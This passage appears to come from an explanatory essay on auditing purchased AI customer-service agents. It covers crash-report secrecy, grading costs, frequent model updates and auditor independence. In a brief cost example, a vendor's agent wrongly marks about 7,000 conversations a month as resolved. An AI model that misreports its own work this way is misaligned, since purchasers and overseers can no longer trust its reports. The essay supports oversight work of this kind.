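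Companies can also claim too much secrecy. They can ask NHTSA to withhold the description of a crash, the software version and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Consumer Reports argues that details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. An auditor especially needs the software version, because without it they can't tell whether an update fixed the problem.

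Cost is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. If two graders each spend 15 minutes on each of the shop's 1,000 cases, the grading takes 500 hours, or $25,000 at $50 an hour. If the shop pays the vendor $1 for each conversation marked resolved, the 7,000 wrongly marked ones cost it $7,000 a month. If an audit let the shop stop paying for those, the savings would cover the grading in about four months. Reporting requirements can also take fairly little work. NHTSA estimates that companies spend a combined 19,208 hours a year on its crash-reporting program, roughly the work of ten full-time employees.

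Small purchasers may still be unable to afford an audit. They could share one if they use the same product in similar ways, though the result would be less reliable for a shop with unusual customers.

Auditing is harder when the vendor replaces the model often. An auditor who checks 50 conversations a week has 300 after six weeks. If none of them contains a serious failure, that is enough to rule out a serious failure rate above 1 percent. If the vendor replaces the model after two weeks, the auditor has only 100 conversations from the old version and has to start again. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They would combine occasional thorough reviews with continuous automated checks and a new review after each major change. A purchaser could also require the vendor to keep the old version available until the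 new one has passed a minimum number of checks.

An auditor paid by the vendor has a reason to be lenient, because the vendor may not rehire it after a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited. They also want standard contracts to stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and a nonprofit body that follows government-approved standards and can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. In the shop's case, a simpler solution is for the shop to pay the auditor. The shop loses money when the agent fails, so it has much less reason than the vendor to want a flattering result. But a manager who championed the purchase may still want one, so the auditor should report to someone else at the shop and let a second auditor regrade some of the cases.
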